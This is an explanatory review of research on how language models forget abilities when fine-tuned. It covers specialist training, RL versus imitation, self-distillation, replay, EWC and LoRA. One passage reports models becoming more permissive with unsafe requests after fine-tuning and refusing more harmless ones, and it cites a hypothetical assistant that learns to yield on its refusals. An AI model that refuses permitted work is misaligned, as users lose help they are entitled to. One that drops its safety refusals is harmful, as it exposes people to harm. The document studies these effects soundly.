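A fine-tuned model can seem worse to users even when it knows as much as before. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) therefore sorted abilities into three groups, which they measured with 28 existing benchmarks. CAN covers what a model can do with an ideal prompt, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages. WILL covers what it does by default, including which requests it refuses and how long its answers are. HOW covers how reliably it carries out a task, including whether it follows instructions, uses tools correctly and keeps to what was agreed earlier in a conversation.

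The lead researchers work at Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information. Their experiment resembles what a company might do with a model it has bought. They took seven finished models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 billion to 80 billion weights, and trained them further on law or medicine. They report changes relative to the original score, so a fall from 80% to 70% counts as −12.5%.

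How much the models lost depended heavily on the type of training. The team compared instruction fine-tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model sees two answers to the same request and learns to favour the better one. The models lost 12.7% on average after instruction fine-tuning but less than 3% after DPO, even in a control run designed to rule out differences in the data. DPO also restored some of the lost abilities when it followed instruction fine-tuning.

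Ordinary tests can miss abilities that a model loses when it is fine-tuned. After training on legal material, a Qwen model with 80 billion weights scored 0.4% higher on a broad knowledge test and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

The families also reacted very differently to the same legal fine-tuning. These are average changes in four measures:

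| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the relevant information answers cover | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length and detail of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

Some of these changes may be welcome, since plenty of users would prefer shorter answers with fewer bullet points. The drop in coverage is harder to justify, because the shorter answers also leave out information. Llama's performance across languages fell by up to 29.4%, and it got 16.6% worse at keeping track of a conversation over several turns. All three families handled long documents about as well as before. Larger models did not consistently forget less than smaller ones, although they did in most of the comparisons by Harmon and colleagues.

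In the study of base models becoming assistants, mathematics improved the most. But when Thede and colleagues trained finished assistants on law or medicine, mathematics and code accounted for most of the loss in knowledge and skills. This is likely because a finished assistant has already had the training that brings out its mathematical ability, so further training on legal questions can add little to that ability and may undo some of it. If so, what a model loses depends on its earlier training and on what the new material leaves out, and no ability is safe or fragile in general.

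A model can also lose its learned refusals, which depend on the same weights as its other abilities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that learns from what satisfies its users. Most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to give in, even though no one has attacked it. Thede and colleagues measured a modest shift in this direction in real models. After DPO, the score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 1.1% in Qwen models and 7.1% in Llama models. After instruction fine-tuning, Llama and Gemma models refused more harmless requests that lacked some information, and their scores for complying fell by 17.5% and 54.9%. Some of that may be reasonable caution. Still, a company that fine-tunes a model should check whether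 it has become too permissive with some requests or too reluctant with others.

### Attempts to limit the damage

One remedy that takes little compute is model merging, which combines the weights of the old and new models, in the simplest case by averaging them. Harmon and colleagues tried it on three models, and it failed on two. One merged model, based on the reasoning model OpenThinker3, often repeated words or phrases and never reached an answer.

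Whether merging works seems to depend on how far training moved the weights. This can be measured by dividing the overall size of the changes by the overall size of the original weights. The ratio was 87% for the Coder model and just over 20% for OpenThinker3, and merging failed for both. It was only 1.8% for the earlier OpenThinker model, where merging improved the results slightly. A mixture of two sets of weights can work badly even when each set works well alone, and this is more likely when the two are far apart. Three cases are too few to establish a threshold.

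Thede and colleagues had more success with a more selective form of merging, but including more of the fine-tuned weights made the model better at legal work and worse at other tasks. Adapters, often called LoRA, are small sets of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. With larger adapters, the model also improved more at legal work and lost more of its other abilities. Both methods reduced the losses by limiting how much the model changed.

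The two studies disagree on whether models forget less when trained on more varied material, which lets them practise other things. Harmon and colleagues found that reasoning models trained on a mixture of subjects generally forgot less than those trained only on mathematics or code. When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal data with general data, some abilities held up better and others worse. Removing the general half of the legal mixture also had mixed effects.

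The second experiment is better controlled because it changed only the data, while the first compares released models that differ in many other ways. But the legal mixture was already half general data, so replacing it was a smaller change than going from pure code to a broad mixture. Variety may help most when the original data is extremely narrow.

### Requests that need two abilities

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest losses. The team compared 19 fine-tuned models with their parents, the models they were fine-tuned from. Eight had specialized in mathematics and eight in programming, and these 16 were popular downloads from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. The team trained the other three to estimate the nutritional content of meals from English descriptions.

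Fine-tuning greatly improved the trained skills but cut scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. The share of requests unrelated to food that one nutrition model recognized fell from 99.6% to 10.7% after fine-tuning, and the model might respond to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate estimate. The table shows averages for the parent models, the fine-tuned models and the team's proposed remedy.

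| Ability | Parent | Fine-tuned | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics models* | | | |
| Competition mathematics (trained) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Following instructions | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Mathematics in several languages | 90.6 | 50.2 | 87.5 |
| *Programming models* | | | |
| Programming (trained) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Answering questions in conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
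| *Nutrition models* | | | |
| Recognizing requests not about food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |
| Replying in the language of the request | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

The average loss of 33.2 points gives equal weight to eleven scores, two of which come from the nutrition models and fell by more than 75 points each. Without those two scores, the average loss is still large, at 23.7 points, and it comes from models that people download.

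The losses matter most when one request needs both a new skill and an old one. One test sets mathematics problems with conditions on how the answer must be written. In one example, the fine-tuned model solved a polynomial problem correctly but used a capital R when the instructions allowed only lowercase letters. Across the test, correct solutions rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, while the score for following the conditions fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. If correctness and following the conditions were independent, the share of answers that achieved both would have fallen from about 20% to 14%, despite the gain in mathematics.

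The fine-tuned models also gave more accurate estimates than their parent models for meals described in other languages, but they almost never replied in the language of the request. A user who reads only Spanish may therefore be unable to read the more accurate estimate.

The remedy needs no further training. First, the fine-tuned model answers the request. Then the parent model receives the request and that answer, with instructions to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply. For example, if a request asks for the solution to a mathematics problem in lowercase, the parent can take the solution from the fine-tuned model and put it into lowercase itself.

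Tang and colleagues judge the combination by how much of the gap between the parent model and the specialist it closes. In competition mathematics, the parent scores 11.3, the specialist 56.0, and the combination 53.8, which closes about 95% of the gap. On average, the combination keeps 92% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovers 94% of the lost general abilities.

The researchers used the nutrition task to test whether a second attempt would help by itself. The parent's estimates stayed poor when it received its own earlier answer, and the fine-tuned model still failed to recognize requests that were not about food when it received its own. So the combination needs both models. The parent also seems to rely more on the fine-tuned model's answer when that answer is useful. In one pair of models, the part of the prompt containing this answer received 37% of the parent's attention (a measure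 of how strongly each part of a text influences what the model writes) for meals, and 15% for unrelated requests.

The specialist can also improve the answers of a model from another company. On the English nutrition test, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 4 billion weights had an average error of 16.5, compared with 17.4 for Google's much stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. When Gemini received the small model's answers, its error fell to 14.1.

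The paper also gives mathematical bounds on how much worse the combination can be than the better of the two models. These bounds offer limited reassurance because they assume that the parent can already recognize when the specialist's answer is relevant. In practice, the parent sometimes fails at its own part of the task. For example, the smallest parent in the mathematics group often returned only the final result and ignored instructions to include particular words or sections.

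This method avoids forgetting by never changing the model that writes the final reply, so we can't use it to find out whether the specialist's old abilities are gone or still there but inaccessible. It also requires keeping the old model and running two models for every request.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The studies disagree partly because they use different units. In the earlier example, where accuracy on a test falls from 80% to 70%, Tang and colleagues would report a loss of 10 points. Thede and colleagues would report 12.5%, which is "major" on their scale. If no wrong answers had become right, Harmon and colleagues would report 8%, which they call "low". Someone reading only the summaries would think these were three quite different results.

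The training also differed. Harmon and colleagues mostly tested released models, and developers presumably don't release versions that have obviously gone wrong. Thede and colleagues used one fixed training setup for all seven models, which may have suited Qwen better than Gemma. Adjusting the settings for each model might have reduced the losses. The nutrition models were trained on an unusually narrow task, so their large losses are not surprising.

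Even released models vary widely in how much they forget. OpenMath2, a mathematics model with 8 billion weights, lost the correct answers to 28.8% of all test questions. Its parent had known 54.5% of the answers, after correcting for lucky guesses, so more than half of that knowledge no longer showed up in the test. OpenThinker2, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights and more varied training data, lost 2.9% and gained 37.5% on written mathematics. A model can therefore learn something new without severe forgetting.

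The amount of fine-tuning data does not fully explain how much a model forgets. Models trained on small sets of reasoning examples forgot little. For example, a version of LIMO lost 3.0% overall but gained 35.1% on written mathematics. With large datasets, the results ranged from almost no change to the losses of OpenMath2, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained them. They also saw no systematic difference between supervised and reinforcement learning in these models, although controlled experiments have found one.

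It is hard to say where a model that learns at work would fall in this range. Its training material would be narrow, like OpenMath2's, but each update would be small, like LIMO's. None of the three studies kept updating a model over many rounds, so they can't show whether small losses would add up.

The last difference between the studies is whether they count a correct answer in the wrong form as forgotten. Harmon and colleagues tried not to, so they gave base models worked examples and used another language model to find answers that were embedded in code or given as a number when the test required a letter. Tang and colleagues did count such answers in several of their tests, by making the form of the reply part of the task.

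Both studies include code-reasoning models from the Nemotron line. Harmon and colleagues found that one with 14 billion weights lost 14.9% of its answers and gained 5.8%. Tang and colleagues found that the score of one the same size, possibly a different version, fell by 73.4 points on answering questions in conversation. The tests were different, so the form of the answers may not explain the whole gap. The more forgiving method is better for finding out what a model still knows, but a correct answer wrapped in Python code is still wrong for a company whose payroll software expects a single number.

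## Does a model forget less when it learns from its own attempts?

When researchers train the same model on the same questions with either imitation or reinforcement learning (RL), imitation makes it forget much more. But in the released models that Harmon and colleagues compared, RL seemed to cause at least as much forgetting as imitation.

RL is on-policy, so the model trains on answers it has just produced. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers usually come from a person or another model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that this difference explains the forgetting. Making a model's own good answers more likely is a modest change because it already had some chance of giving them, whereas an outside answer may be one it would almost never have given.

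### An example with three answers

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and both B and C are correct. If training rewards every correct answer until A disappears, and B stays three times as likely as C, the model will answer B 75% of the time and C 25%. If the model instead learns to imitate a source that always gives C, it will answer C every time. Both methods make the model always correct, but imitation also removes B, which was its more common correct answer before training.

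KL divergence measures the size of such a change. For each answer, one takes the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities:

KL(new‖old) = Σ new(y) × ln( new(y) / old(y) )

The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and it is zero if nothing has changed.

| | A | B | C | KL(new‖old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
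| Before training | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After rewarding whatever is correct | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 × ln 2.5 + 0.25 × ln 2.5 = 0.92 |
| After imitating C | 0 | 0 | 1 | ln 10 = 2.30 |

A model that is right 40% of the time must move at least 0.92 nats from its original version to become always right. This minimum is −ln 0.4, the negative logarithm of the model's original chance of being right. For a model that starts out right only 1% of the time, the minimum is 4.6 nats. So even training that changes a model as little as possible has to change it a lot on a task that it nearly always fails.

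The order of the two distributions matters. KL(old‖new) averages using the old probabilities, and here it is infinite for both kinds of training because A had a 60% chance before and has none now. Real models never reach exactly zero. If A keeps a 1% chance after RL, and A and B each keep a 0.5% chance after imitation, KL(old‖new) is 2.09 nats for RL and 3.87 for imitation, so RL still changes the model less.

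Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL ends at the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL(new‖old), which is the 0.92 solution here. Their proof assumes that each round of training fits the rewarded answers almost perfectly, but ordinary training takes small steps, and B gains faster than C because the model produces it more often. In a model with one adjustable number per answer, B would reach about 95% by the time A fell to 1%, and C would fall to 4%. The total change would be about 1.02 nats, still less than half as much as with imitation, but C, a correct answer, would be rarer than before training.

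### How much less RL forgets

*RL's Razor* tested a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights, trained on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion weights, trained to pick up a can. Gentler training settings usually cause less forgetting but also less learning, so the team trained dozens of versions with each method and compared the best trade-offs. They measured forgetting with six general tests for the language model and with opening and closing drawers for the robot.

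As RL improved the new skill, scores on earlier tasks hardly changed. They fell substantially with imitation, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp loss. Versions of Qwen with 7 and 14 billion weights showed the same trade-off under imitation, so greater size did not prevent forgetting here. Imitation also changed the model's internal representations more than RL did. On a measure of how similarly the model represents unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, where 1 is the maximum, the score was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after imitation.

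*RL's Razor* plots the gap in test scores as curves, but Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) report numbers in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and tested them on the others, plus mathematics and two safety tests. In the imitation runs, a much larger Llama model supplied the answers. Each cell shows the points gained on the trained task, then the average points lost on the rest. A negative loss is a small improvement.

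| Trained task | Llama 8B, imitation | Llama 8B, RL | Qwen 7B, imitation | Qwen 7B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Models forgot less with RL than with imitation in all six cases, although imitation taught instruction following better. The gap was even wider in a separate test of conversation, where judges preferred Llama's replies to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time before training, 42.0% after RL on the arithmetic puzzles, and 0% after imitation. The drop to zero suggests that the imitation-trained model was answering ordinary requests as if they were puzzles, much as the nutrition model answered a greeting with a carbohydrate estimate.

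RL differs from imitation in other ways, so both teams tried to find which difference explains why it forgets less. One difference is that RL makes wrong answers less likely as well as making right ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, a version of RL that learned only from its own correct answers forgot as little as the full method. A method that used outside answers but also made wrong ones less likely forgot about as much as imitation. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty that usually keeps RL from changing a model too much, and this had little effect on forgetting except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

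The answers also have to be recent. Chen and colleagues collected correct answers from each model once, before training, and then trained the model to imitate them. The smallest Llama model, trained this way on general knowledge, lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it imitated the larger model's answers and 0.3 with RL. Two Qwen models showed little or no forgetting when the team collected new answers from them before every pass through the questions. So repeatedly training a model on an old archive of its own good work might still damage it.

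### Does the size of the change predict forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal also claim, more ambitiously, that KL(old‖new), measured only on the new task, can predict how much a model will forget. This would be useful because nobody can test everything a language model could do before the new training.

Their strongest evidence comes from a small image network. The researchers trained it on 500 handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. The task was to say whether a digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one, so the network had many equally correct ways to answer, as in the example with B and C. Across roughly 500 runs with each of five training methods, a curve based on KL(old‖new) accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing (R² = 0.96). KL(new‖old) accounted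 for 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for at most 58%. In the language models, KL(old‖new) accounted for 71%.

Because the small network had only ten possible labels, the researchers could calculate which correct answers would change it least, a calculation that would be impractical with a language model. When they trained the network to imitate those answers, it forgot less than it did with RL. Imitating the outputs of a network trained by RL worked about as well as RL. So imitation doesn't have to cause severe forgetting if the answers are close enough to what the model would have produced. For most workplace tasks, however, nobody can list all the correct answers and calculate the closest ones.

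Chen and colleagues tested the prediction on language models, also using KL(old‖new). Across 18 runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The correlation is weak partly because the runs cover different tasks, and the arithmetic puzzles produced far larger KL values than the others. Taking the logarithm of KL reduces their influence and raises the correlation to about 0.62.

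RL had both low KL and little forgetting in every case, so KL separates RL from imitation. It is much worse at ranking different kinds of imitation. The team compared imitating a model's own earlier answers with imitating a larger model's, for two models and three tasks. In four of these six comparisons, the version with the higher KL had forgotten less. On general knowledge, for example, a small Qwen model had three times the KL after imitating the larger model's answers as after imitating its own (9.2 against 3.0), but it lost 11.9 points instead of 14.0.

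The theory does not easily explain why a model forgets when it trains on its own earlier answers. Filtering those answers for correctness should give the always-correct distribution closest to the original model, like the 0.75 and 0.25 in the example. This probably fails because the researchers collected only five answers per question. A long answer can be worded in countless ways, and imitation makes the few sampled wordings much more likely than all the others, whereas RL keeps sampling new ones.

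Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) repeated the test in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. When models learned invented news stories, a larger KL was correlated with more forgetting. When they learned biomedical texts, three of the four correlations were negative. Each correlation rests on only six runs, so the evidence is weak, but it is another reason not to treat a small KL as a guarantee against forgetting.

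It is also unclear why a change on the new task should damage old ones. *RL's Razor* found that, in the small network, training steps that changed KL more also tended to point in the direction that raised the loss on clothing. This fits the general rule about opposing gradients, but it doesn't explain why the gradients oppose each other.

### A model as its own teacher

RL needs a score for every attempt, and a lot of office work has no such score. A company is more likely to have examples of good work. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for a model to learn from such examples while still learning from its own attempts. Distillation trains one model to match another's outputs, and in self-distillation both are copies of the same model.

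Suppose we want a model to handle a customer's request the way an experienced employee did. One copy of the model, the student, gets only the request and writes an answer. A second copy, the teacher, also gets the employee's answer. The teacher calculates its own probabilities for each token of the student's answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Where the employee's answer doesn't affect the teacher's probabilities, the two copies nearly agree, so the student changes very little. After each step, the teacher's weights also move slightly towards the student's, so the teacher improves during training.

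This can work because, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a model can sometimes judge an answer better than it can write one unaided. In the tool task, the untrained model chose the right software call 42% of the time, and 100% of the time with the example in view. This gain is expected, since the example contains the right call. More informatively, the model with the example stayed closer to the original (0.68 nats of KL(new‖old)) than a model trained to imitate the examples (1.26 nats). The method is derived by minimising KL(student‖teacher), but KL(teacher‖student) worked better in practice.

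The table gives the results for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that learned to answer chemistry questions.

| | Chemistry | Following instructions | Programming | Average of six older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 | 74.3 | 65.8 | 65.5 |
| Imitation | 66.2 | 35.3 | 54.8 | 53.4 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 66.8 | 68.9 | 64.5 |

With self-distillation, the model learned more chemistry and kept its older abilities far better. Their average score fell by only one point, but instruction following fell by 7.5 points and programming rose by 3.1. So a method that hardly lowers the average can still change individual abilities by much more. After training on tools or medicine, the average fell by only 0.1 points, while instruction following fell by 2.4 points with tools and 2.0 with medicine.

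The method also taught the model new facts about natural disasters in 2025. The model got 89% of the direct questions completely right, compared with 80% after imitation. On questions that needed the facts indirectly, such as which countries required aid that year, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after imitation. For these results, the teacher saw both the article and a worked answer. When the teacher saw only the article, the student scored 75% on direct questions.

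Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation and four times as long. It also requires a model that learns well from examples in its context window. In chemistry, it did worse than imitation with a 3-billion-weight model, but about four points better with 7 billion weights and seven with 14 billion. Some student models also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." although they had been given no text. *iSDFT* (2026) lists as another limitation that the method treats the teacher's probabilities as the complete solution and not just as a direction in which to move.

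Learning from a teacher that already knows the answer can also make a model worse. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five models that reason at length before they answer, using a teacher that was given full solutions to mathematics problems. All five models got worse at competition mathematics. The smallest model's score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%.

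The loss appeared mainly when the models had room for more than 30,000 tokens of reasoning. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000, they did about as well as before or better, so testing only at those limits would have missed the problem. Kaur and colleagues think the cause is that a teacher given the solution rarely needs words like "wait" and "maybe", which a student might use when it stops to check its work. The trained models used fewer of these words. A teacher given only the final answer did less damage, and a larger teacher with no extra information improved the smallest model.

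Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had better results with an Olmo reasoning model. Its score on medical questions rose from 31.2% to 43.7%, and its answers became about 9% shorter. But they measured only medical accuracy and answer length, so they would not have detected a loss in long mathematical reasoning.

### Learning from documents

A new employee also learns from manuals, reports and emails, which contain neither scored attempts nor model answers. Padmanabhan and colleagues train models on such documents with a related method called context distillation. They split a document at the start of a sentence and give the preceding text only to the teacher model. The teacher and student models then both predict the sentence token by token. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, so the student has to store in its weights the information the teacher gets from the preceding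 text.

This training is not on-policy, because the sentences come from the document and not from the model. The team tried it on four models with 3 to 8 billion weights. These are the results for one Qwen model that learned from 5,000 invented news stories:

| | New facts | Following instructions | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, best for new facts | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
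| Ordinary fine-tuning, limited losses | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| Context distillation, limited losses | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

For the last two rows, the researchers chose the learning rate that taught the most facts without lowering any of the three older abilities by more than about five points. Ordinary fine-tuning then preserved those abilities about as well as context distillation did, but the model learned more facts with context distillation. At the highest learning rate, context distillation also caused less forgetting, with instruction following falling by 8.4 points, compared with 14.9 for ordinary fine-tuning.

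The researchers also had each model reword the documents and then trained it on its own wording. This didn't reliably reduce forgetting, and the Qwen model in the table ended up slightly worse at following instructions than when it was trained on the original text. Each model reworded the documents before training began, so this result fits the finding that a model's own answers have to come from its current version to reduce forgetting.

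In this study, ordinary fine-tuning mostly damaged the abilities that a model had gained when its developer turned it from a base model into an assistant. The correlation between an ability's earlier gain and its later loss was 0.83 or higher in three of the four models, and 0.56 in the fourth. The method exaggerates this link somewhat, because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the same assistant score, so a score that was high by chance would inflate both. But the pattern also held in reverse for the fourth model, which had become worse at a set of reasoning puzzles when it became an assistant. Fine-tuning on the news stories raised its score on them from 47.4 to 53.9, close to the base model's 56.5. Fine-tuning therefore seems to move a model part of the way back towards its base version, which would explain why mathematics, programming and following instructions decline together.

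### Many updates, and abilities outside the tests

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues taught one model chemistry, then tool use, then medicine, the longest sequence in these experiments. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while it learned the next, but with imitation, each skill declined as soon as training moved on. A model that updated every working day would go through about 250 rounds in a year. On-policy training keeps the model close to its previous version in each round, but over many rounds it may still move far from the version the developer tested. Three tasks are too few to show whether small losses would add up or later updates would repair them.

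The tasks were also fairly close to what the models could already do. In a simplified simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL also caused forgetting once the new task was far enough from the model's existing behaviour. This matters if continual learning is meant to fill gaps in a model's abilities, because the model's own attempts rarely succeed where it is weakest.

The tests of older abilities were narrow too. The six tests in *RL's Razor* and the self-distillation study cover areas such as common sense, general knowledge and short programming tasks. They don't cover other languages, long conversations or refusals, and Thede and colleagues had found losses in all three after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues included safety tests, but their main results average those scores with the rest. KL on the new task can't show which abilities have declined either, because it is one number for the whole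 change.

All of this training also relied on answers that a program could check, demonstrations by experts or stronger models, or carefully selected documents. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues leave noisy demonstrations and conversations with users to future work, but these are much of what a model would have to learn from in an ordinary job.

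## Can old abilities be protected, and what does the protection cost?

Training a model on its own attempts reduces forgetting as a side effect. Engineers can also protect old abilities deliberately by retraining the model on old material, holding important weights in place, confining new learning to a small part of the network, or repairing the model afterwards. Most of these methods need examples of the old abilities or some measure of what those abilities depend on. So when engineers choose a safeguard, they may also be unintentionally choosing which abilities survive.

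### Rehearsing old material

Replay, which mixes old examples into new training, allowed the earlier model with two weights to solve both tasks. The usual objection is that a company that fine-tunes a model rarely has the data its developer trained it on. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), lists replay's high storage requirements as a drawback and adds that keeping old samples can raise privacy problems.

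Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, store nothing and have the model write its own old material. Before the new training starts, they freeze a copy of the model and sample text from it. The model then trains on two losses at once:

L_total = L_new + λ × L_replay

L_new measures the model's errors on the new task. L_replay measures how far its predictions on the sampled text have moved from those of the frozen copy, and λ sets the weight of L_replay. The version that worked best uses KL(old‖new), measured on old material. *RL's Razor* used the same quantity to predict forgetting, but measured it on the new task.

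In the simplest test, a language model with 2 million weights learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one after another. With ordinary training, it completely lost each skill as it learned the next ones, but it kept them all when its training included examples of the earlier tasks that it had written itself.

The team also taught Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, to a finished assistant, Llama 3.2 with a billion weights. Given only the marker that opens a text, the assistant wrote texts such as the start of a paper on a clinical trial, a piece on the origins of Cinderella and some Python code. When the team applied the KL penalty to such text during Verilog training, the model's scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell.

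The penalty worked equally well on text from the training data of another model, OLMo 3. But when the researchers used that text as ordinary training data, the assistant forgot more than it did with no replay. They think this is because it had to learn unfamiliar text, whereas the KL penalty only discourages its predictions from changing. A company that mixes some general web text into its fine-tuning data may therefore make forgetting worse.

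### Lack of room, or the way training proceeds?

A network might forget because it has no spare capacity, or because its training doesn't reward it for keeping old abilities. Marek and colleagues find both causes, in different models. They cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, or roughly 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million weights. They trained one small model on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000, then taught both Spanish with replay. The model trained on fewer tokens learned more Spanish without getting worse at English. In the other model, every improvement in Spanish made its English worse, and a larger λ only changed the balance between the two.

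So when a model has spare capacity, forgetting comes from how it is trained, and replay mostly prevents it. Some forgetting is unavoidable once that capacity is nearly used up. In these experiments, replay made much more difference than model size did.

Room may matter most for the small models that companies like because they are cheap to run. Developers train some of these on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, which probably leaves little room. But most of the experiments used models with at most 46 million weights, and the researchers estimated room indirectly, from a model's size and how well it had learned its original data, so we can't tell from them how much room a leading model has left.

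A low learning rate also reduced forgetting, but halving an already low rate roughly doubled the number of training steps and reduced forgetting only a little more. Replay allowed fast training with little forgetting. By default, it increased the text in each step by a quarter, and the KL penalty also required running the frozen copy on the added text.

Protecting old abilities may take more work the longer a model keeps learning. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) argue that such a model has more to rehearse every month, and that modern models go through several stages of training, each of which adds abilities worth keeping. Self-written text only partly solves this. The samples from Llama resembled web pages, not conversations, so they did not directly rehearse refusing a request or following instructions, and the three tests did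 not cover those abilities. A model that updated every day would also be rehearsing text written by a version of itself that had trained on earlier self-written text, and its mistakes might build up.

### Holding important weights in place

In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which needs old examples only once. Suppose a network has learned an old task and ended up with the weights θ*. While it learns the new task, it minimizes:

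L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which measures how much the network's predictions on the old task change when weight *i* changes. It is as if a spring pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on important weights.

The model with two weights shows what this can and can't do. Its old task was to answer 2 for the input (1, 1), and its new task is to answer 3 for (1, 0). Both weights matter equally to the old task, so F is 1 for each.

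| Protection | Final weights | New task (target 3) | Old task (target 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 3 | 4 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| EWC, λ = 9 | (1.2, 1) | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Replay | (3, −1) | 3 | 2 |

EWC only splits the error between the two tasks. The old answer depends on the sum of the weights, so lowering the second weight would offset raising the first. EWC never finds this solution because it penalizes each change separately. A version that accounted for pairs of weights would find it, but in a network with a billion weights it would have to handle about half a quintillion pairs.

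EWC can also hold back harmless learning. If the new task is to answer 2 for the input (1, −1), unprotected training solves it without affecting performance on the old task. With EWC and λ = 1, the model's answer reaches only 1.33.

Recent work on language models often uses the idea behind EWC but not its exact formula. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) tested a simpler penalty on changing any weight, regardless of its importance. They trained the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.5 on medical exam questions. Without the penalty, its medical score rose from 63.1% to 75.3%, while its average on nine other tests fell from 64.0% to 56.4%. With it, the model scored 74.9% on medicine and 62.1% on the other tests.

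They also tried a method that estimates which parts of the network matter and slows learning there. The model scored 74.2% on medicine but only 57.5% on the other tests, so the estimate gave hardly any protection in this case. Penalties like this one don't make the finished model larger or slower, but they can be nearly useless if the measure of importance is poor.

### Learning in a small part of the network

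A third approach limits where learning can happen. The most popular method is the LoRA adapter, which leaves a table of weights W frozen and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

W_new = W + BA

If the matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the adapter has only 131,072. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, and a company can keep a separate adapter for each customer.

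The title of a 2024 paper by Dan Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, sums up what many people expect from adapters. The medical experiment fits that expectation. With LoRA, Qwen scored 73.2% on medicine, about two points less than with full fine-tuning, and 62.1% on the nine other tests. But when Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-weight model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

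An adapter's small size protects old abilities less than it suggests. The product BA has the same dimensions as W and can change how the model responds to every token. Training doesn't specify which old responses to preserve, so the adapter may badly damage old abilities while learning little. Abro and Tahir also cite evidence that LoRA adds strong new patterns unlike those in the original weights, and that weakening these patterns reduces forgetting.

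Sparse memory fine-tuning is more selective. Lin and colleagues used a model with 1.3 billion weights in which a memory of a million slots replaces one of the ordinary layers. For each token, the model looks up a few dozen slots and combines their contents. Training all the slots that new material uses still caused forgetting, because some of them do general work, such as handling grammar. The researchers therefore count how often ordinary web text uses each slot, and score the slots like this:

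score = share of the new batch's lookups × ln( 1,001 / (background batches using the slot + 1) )

Suppose there are 1,000 background batches of web text, and one slot receives 2% of the new batch's lookups but appears in every background batch. Its score is 0.02 × ln(1,001/1,001), which is zero. Another slot receives only 0.5% of the lookups but appears in just nine background batches, so its score is 0.005 × ln(1,001/10), or about 0.023. Training changes only the second slot.

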